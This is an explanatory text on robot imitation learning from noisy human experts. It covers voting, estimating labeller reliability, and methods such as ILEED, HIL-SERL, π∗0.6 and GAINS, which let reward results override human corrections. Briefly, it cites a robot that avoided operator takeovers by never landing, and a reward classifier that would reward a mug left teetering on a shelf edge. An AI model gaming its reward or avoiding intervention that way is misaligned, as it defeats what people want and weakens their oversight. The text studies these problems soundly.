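Taking the majority vote of three experts who err independently cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, but it takes three times the labour. When each expert is wrong 40% of the time (η = 0.4), voting cuts the error rate only to 35%, so it helps less in the hard states that an uncertain learner asks about most. If each expert is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

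Three expert answers may be more useful on three different states than on one. By the (1 − 2η)² measure used for tired experts, a label with error rate η = 0.2 has a value of 0.36. Labels for three states therefore have a total value of 1.08, while a majority vote of three answers on one state has a value of 0.63. A learner that generalises well between similar states therefore learns less from voting. Voting makes more sense when a state is rare, when a mistake there is serious, or when an algorithm such as NAILGUN requires the error rate to stay below a limit. It works only for recorded states, because two people can't hold the controls at once.

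Shared errors reduce the gain. Suppose the gripper hides the mug in 10% of the images, and everyone picks the same wrong action in those. In the other images they err independently 11% of the time, so each person's overall error rate is still 20%. The majority is now wrong 13% of the time. If all the errors are shared, it is wrong 20% of the time, which is no better than one person labelling alone. People who label through the same interface probably do share errors, since Schrum's corrections to driving labels still helped when she based them on another person's style.

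A simple vote also gives everyone equal weight, regardless of skill. If three people make errors independently, at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, their majority is wrong 9.8% of the time, only slightly less often than the best of them alone, so it would help to know who is most accurate.

### What agreement reveals

With known answers, engineers could simply count each person's mistakes. Without them, they can use how often people agree. Let m_i = 1 − 2η_i be person i's margin. If two people err independently, the rate at which they agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, is

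c_ij = m_i · m_j

Three people give three such equations for three unknown margins, and solving them gives

m_1² = c_12 · c_13 / c_23

In the example, the first two people agree on 74% of the states, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Subtracting the rates of disagreement gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so m_1² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 and η_1 = 0.1, which is correct. Two people would not be enough, because they give one equation for two unknowns. The engineers also have to assume that most people are right more often than wrong, since three people with error rates of 1 − η_i would agree just as often. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method extends the idea to questions with more than two possible answers and to people who make some mistakes more often than others.

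These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that labellers make mistakes independently. Suppose two people make exactly the same mistakes in 20% of the states, while a third makes independent mistakes in 10%. The formula then gives the first two an error rate of zero and the third one of 26%. The best labeller looks worst, and a vote weighted by these estimates would ignore the only person who could have corrected the others. A few check states with known answers would expose this error.

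### Who is reliable where

One expert may be good at grasping the object and another at placing it on the shelf. Sekhari and colleagues extend RAVIOLI, their selective querying algorithm, to several experts by learning a separate model of each expert's answers. A fixed rule then combines the models, and the learner tries to match the combined policy.

The rule for pooling experts can change which action is chosen. Suppose that in a given state one expert would choose the handle 95% of the time, and two others would each choose the rim 52% of the time. A majority vote on first choices picks the rim. A vote that includes only experts whose margin between the two options exceeds a set level, say 0.1, picks the handle. Following an expert chosen at random also favours the handle, which is selected 64% of the time.

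The guarantee has the same form as for one expert, but its bounds on cost and queries are sums with one term per expert. With M similar experts, the bound on queries is therefore M times as large, and each query needs an answer from every expert. In return, no single expert has to be good at the whole task.

Sekhari and colleagues tested this on cartpole with one, two, three or five simulated experts. Each followed a perfect policy while the cart was in one range of distances from the centre and acted randomly elsewhere, so with more than one expert, none could balance the pole alone. The learner followed whichever expert its models rated as most confident. It did better for the same number of queries than a version that asked at every step, as it had with one expert. It also beat MAMBA, a method that tries out each expert from the current state and uses the task's reward to choose between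 them. MAMBA never solved the task with two or more experts, because no expert could finish an attempt well from any state.

These experts answered at random wherever they were incompetent, so confidence identified skill perfectly. But a margin measures only how consistently someone gives the same answer. A person who always grasps two centimetres too far to the left is very consistent, so the confident majority would count their vote in full.

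Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate skill from recorded demonstrations instead. Their method, ILEED, needs to know only who gave which demonstration. It models person i's choices as

π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) π⋆(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / K

where K is the number of actions and ρ_i(s), between 0 and 1, is the person's expertise in state s. This is the noisy expert of Sriraman and colleagues with η = 1 − ρ_i(s) and mistakes spread evenly over the actions. ILEED computes ρ_i(s) by comparing the skills a state calls for with the skills the person has. It then fits the policy, the states' requirements and people's skills together, so that the observed actions become as likely as possible. If everyone's expertise is 1, this is ordinary behaviour cloning.

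As with a single noisy expert, two explanations can fit the same actions. Suppose one person grasps the mug by the handle 80% of the time and another 70%. The best policy might always use the handle, with their expertise at 0.6 and 0.4, or it might use the handle 80% of the time, with their expertise at 1 and 0.67. Beliaev and colleagues prove that connections between states can determine which explanation is right. If the skill needed for grasping also affects what people do elsewhere, the model can't raise its estimates of everyone's expertise at the grasp without making wrong predictions in other states. Their proof assumes that the learner already knows which skills each state requires and that everyone sometimes visits every state.

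ILEED learned from demonstrations by six human operators who guided a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Its policies succeeded in 66% of trials on average across seven mixtures of the data, compared with 62% for a strong form of cloning. The gain was larger when the data came from only the two weakest operators (47% against 39%), and there was no gain when ILEED had all the data. In chess endgames, ILEED estimated the skill of five groups of players from their moves alone, and the estimates rose with the players' ratings.

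Both of these results used one skill estimate per person, because letting expertise vary between states did not help. The evidence for estimating where each person is reliable comes from a simulation of three consecutive tasks, each with a different expert. When each expert acted correctly only 10% of the time outside their own task, ILEED scored 0.80 and the best single expert scored 0.58. *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) had already applied the same idea to ordinary classification, where annotators may know about different parts of the data.

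ILEED also treats unusual taste as lack of skill. If five people grasp by the handle and a sixth prefers the rim, ILEED gives the sixth a low expertise estimate, however well they grasp. When people want different things, taking the median of their stated preferences, as in the previous section, works better than estimating their expertise.

### Reliability that changes over time

The person who is most accurate in the morning may not be the most accurate in the afternoon. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) describes a method that keeps many weighted guesses at each annotator's current accuracy, updates them as answers come in, and uses them to choose whom to ask next. In the paper's tests, the method predicted the true labels significantly better than a majority vote of all annotators, and it tracked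 accuracy well without being given any correct answers.

For robot runs, *Labeling sequential data from noisy annotations* (2025) also uses the order of the data. The right action at one step is often still right at the next, and the paper's model combines this regularity with estimates of each annotator's reliability. Agreement between pairs of annotators is then enough to identify the model, whereas earlier methods needed agreement among three at a time, which takes more data to measure.

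Neither method can detect a change that all the experts share. If the whole team gradually accepts looser grasps, its members still agree with each other, so their estimated reliability stays high.

### How a result can overrule a correction

If three people all place the grasp too far to the left, comparing their corrections won't reveal the mistake, but the arm will still miss the mug. To learn from the miss, the robot needs a reward for success and an estimate of how much reward follows each action.

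Suppose the arm earns 1 when the mug reaches the shelf, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by 0.99. A person's correction approaches the mug slowly from the side and succeeds 70% of the time after 80 steps, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.99⁸⁰ = 0.31. While exploring, the arm finds that approaching from above succeeds 95% of the time after 40 steps, which is worth 0.64. HG-DAgger would keep copying the person, while reinforcement learning would move the policy towards the approach from above. Luo and colleagues' RLIF cannot make this comparison by itself, because its only reward comes from the person's decisions to take over.

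### Corrections with a success signal: HIL-SERL

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIL-SERL on this principle. For most tasks, training goes as follows:

1. An operator steers the robot for about five minutes to collect around 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns to tell them apart, usually with more than 95% accuracy, and supplies the reward.
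2. The operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot acts on its own, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.
4. The software stores human corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and each update draws equally from the two collections.
5. The robot learns the value of actions from the rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions with the highest values.

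The comparison policy was trained with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and roughly the same number of corrections. The table shows five of the tasks, each tested in 100 trials.

| Task | Training (hours) | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, HG-DAgger | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a USB cable | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
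| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Handing over an object | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial of every task. Luo and colleagues report an average success rate of 49.7% for imitation learning, but this includes two tasks that used plain behavioral cloning. On the ten tasks where they used HG-DAgger, its average was 54%. A hundred successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

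The share of steps under human control also fell to zero during training with HIL-SERL, but it did not fall steadily with HG-DAgger. The shorter times are the clearest sign that the policy had learned from results to depart from people's way of doing the task, since a policy that only copies corrections would not be expected to become faster than the people who give them.

Even so, the corrections were important. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard panel, though the robot still learned to flip an object in a pan. Without either demonstrations or corrections, it learned none of the three tasks. In this system, corrections mainly show the robot where it can find success, and imperfect corrections can do that well.

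When a person rescues a failing attempt, the robot still gets the reward, which can make its earlier mistakes look good. Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly finishing the task through long interventions, because the robot then overestimates the value of its actions, especially early in training.

### Results without a veto over people: π∗0.6

*π∗0.6*, a vision-language-action model, handles much longer tasks. Its value network predicts how many steps remain until success. The software tags an action as positive if it leads to better progress than expected, by a threshold set for each task, and as negative otherwise. The policy trains on all the tagged actions, and at run time it is prompted to produce positive ones. The software tags every human correction as positive, so poor results can count against the robot's own actions but not against a correction.

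For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human interventions. If each ran to the task's ten-minute limit, those 360 attempts would take 60 hours of supervised robot time per round. Boxes finished per hour dropped after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second, when the robot folded and labelled about 90% of the boxes in time. On espresso making and varied laundry, successful attempts per hour more than doubled and failures fell by about half, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations.

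The comparison policies had no interactive corrections, so these figures don't measure how much the corrections contributed. Some of the gains clearly came without them, since the robot's output rose by 50% when it learned to fold T-shirts and shorts only from its own attempts, over two rounds of 300. The developers say that expert operators can't guarantee interventions of consistent quality or improve subtle things such as speed, so their decision to exempt corrections from checking is hard to defend, except as a way to keep training simple.

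### Newer ways to weigh corrections

Most work from 2026 seeks a compromise between copying corrections and ignoring them. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026), Teegavarapu and colleagues explain that a policy that always imitates stored actions keeps getting pulled back towards old behaviour, even after the policy has improved. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value may choose one that nobody has tried, because estimates for such actions are often too high. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus to the value of human corrections, which makes the robot more likely to try them, but poor results can still count against them.

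The timing of takeovers needs the same caution, because the same person can choose different moments to step in when watching the same events. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures five times each and asked them to mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

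GAINS gives the robot 10 points for success and takes away 1 for the action just before a takeover. A good approach therefore keeps a high value even if a nervous operator sometimes interrupts it. The success reward also deals with the spacecraft problem from the section on interventions, where a robot avoided takeovers by never landing. Because takeovers are erratic, the robot learns the whole range of scores that might follow an action, not just the average, and prefers actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. GAINS had a 22% higher success rate than RLIF, though some of that advantage may come from the success reward.

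### What results can and cannot settle

The robot needs enough attempts to tell a better action from a worse one. If a correction leads to success 80% of the time and an alternative 90% of the time, engineers would need about 200 attempts with each for a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Those 400 attempts would take 67 minutes at ten seconds each, or 67 hours at ten minutes each. These figures are rough because a learning algorithm pools evidence from similar states, but they help explain why HIL-SERL could improve on its operators in an afternoon.

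The robot must also be able to try the alternative safely. If a safety driver brakes before every junction, the only way to find out whether the braking is necessary is to drive through without it. Luo and colleagues limited the forces the arm could apply, which made many failed insertions harmless. A robot carrying hot coffee past a child has no such protection, so it should follow the person's correction even if the correction is sometimes unnecessary.

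Success also has to be measurable, and the measure often depends on human judgment. Human raters judged the attempts of π∗0.6, and people supplied the examples for HIL-SERL's classifier. Their mistakes can therefore make the reward wrong. If the classifier labels a mug balanced on the edge of the shelf as a success, the robot is rewarded for leaving it there, and more training will make it do so more reliably. Luo and colleagues therefore collected extra examples of states that their classifiers had misjudged.

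The problem is harder when a correction expresses a preference. Suppose the arm lifts the mug safely by the rim, but the person moves the gripper to the handle because they don't want anything touching the place they drink from. Both grasps succeed every time, but the handle takes ten steps longer. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the handle grasp's value is about 10% lower, so a learner that chooses by results goes back to the rim. The success signal can't show that the correction was wrong, because it doesn't measure what the person cared about.

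Always treating corrections as good, as in π∗0.6, would protect this preference for the handle grasp along with every mistake. *OHP-RL* (2026) also gives corrections more authority, treating them as statements of preference that shape the policy directly. It argues that methods that only partly imitate corrections weaken the person's influence. A penalty for takeovers, as in GAINS, preserves the handle grasp only while someone is watching and willing to step in.

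If a repeated correction makes no difference to success, engineers can ask the person making it why. If the reason is a preference, the engineers can add it to the definition of success. In a similar case from the π∗0.6 work, a T-shirt counted as folded only if the collar was centred and faced up. The earlier policy often failed this test. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, the new policy passed it 97% of the time.
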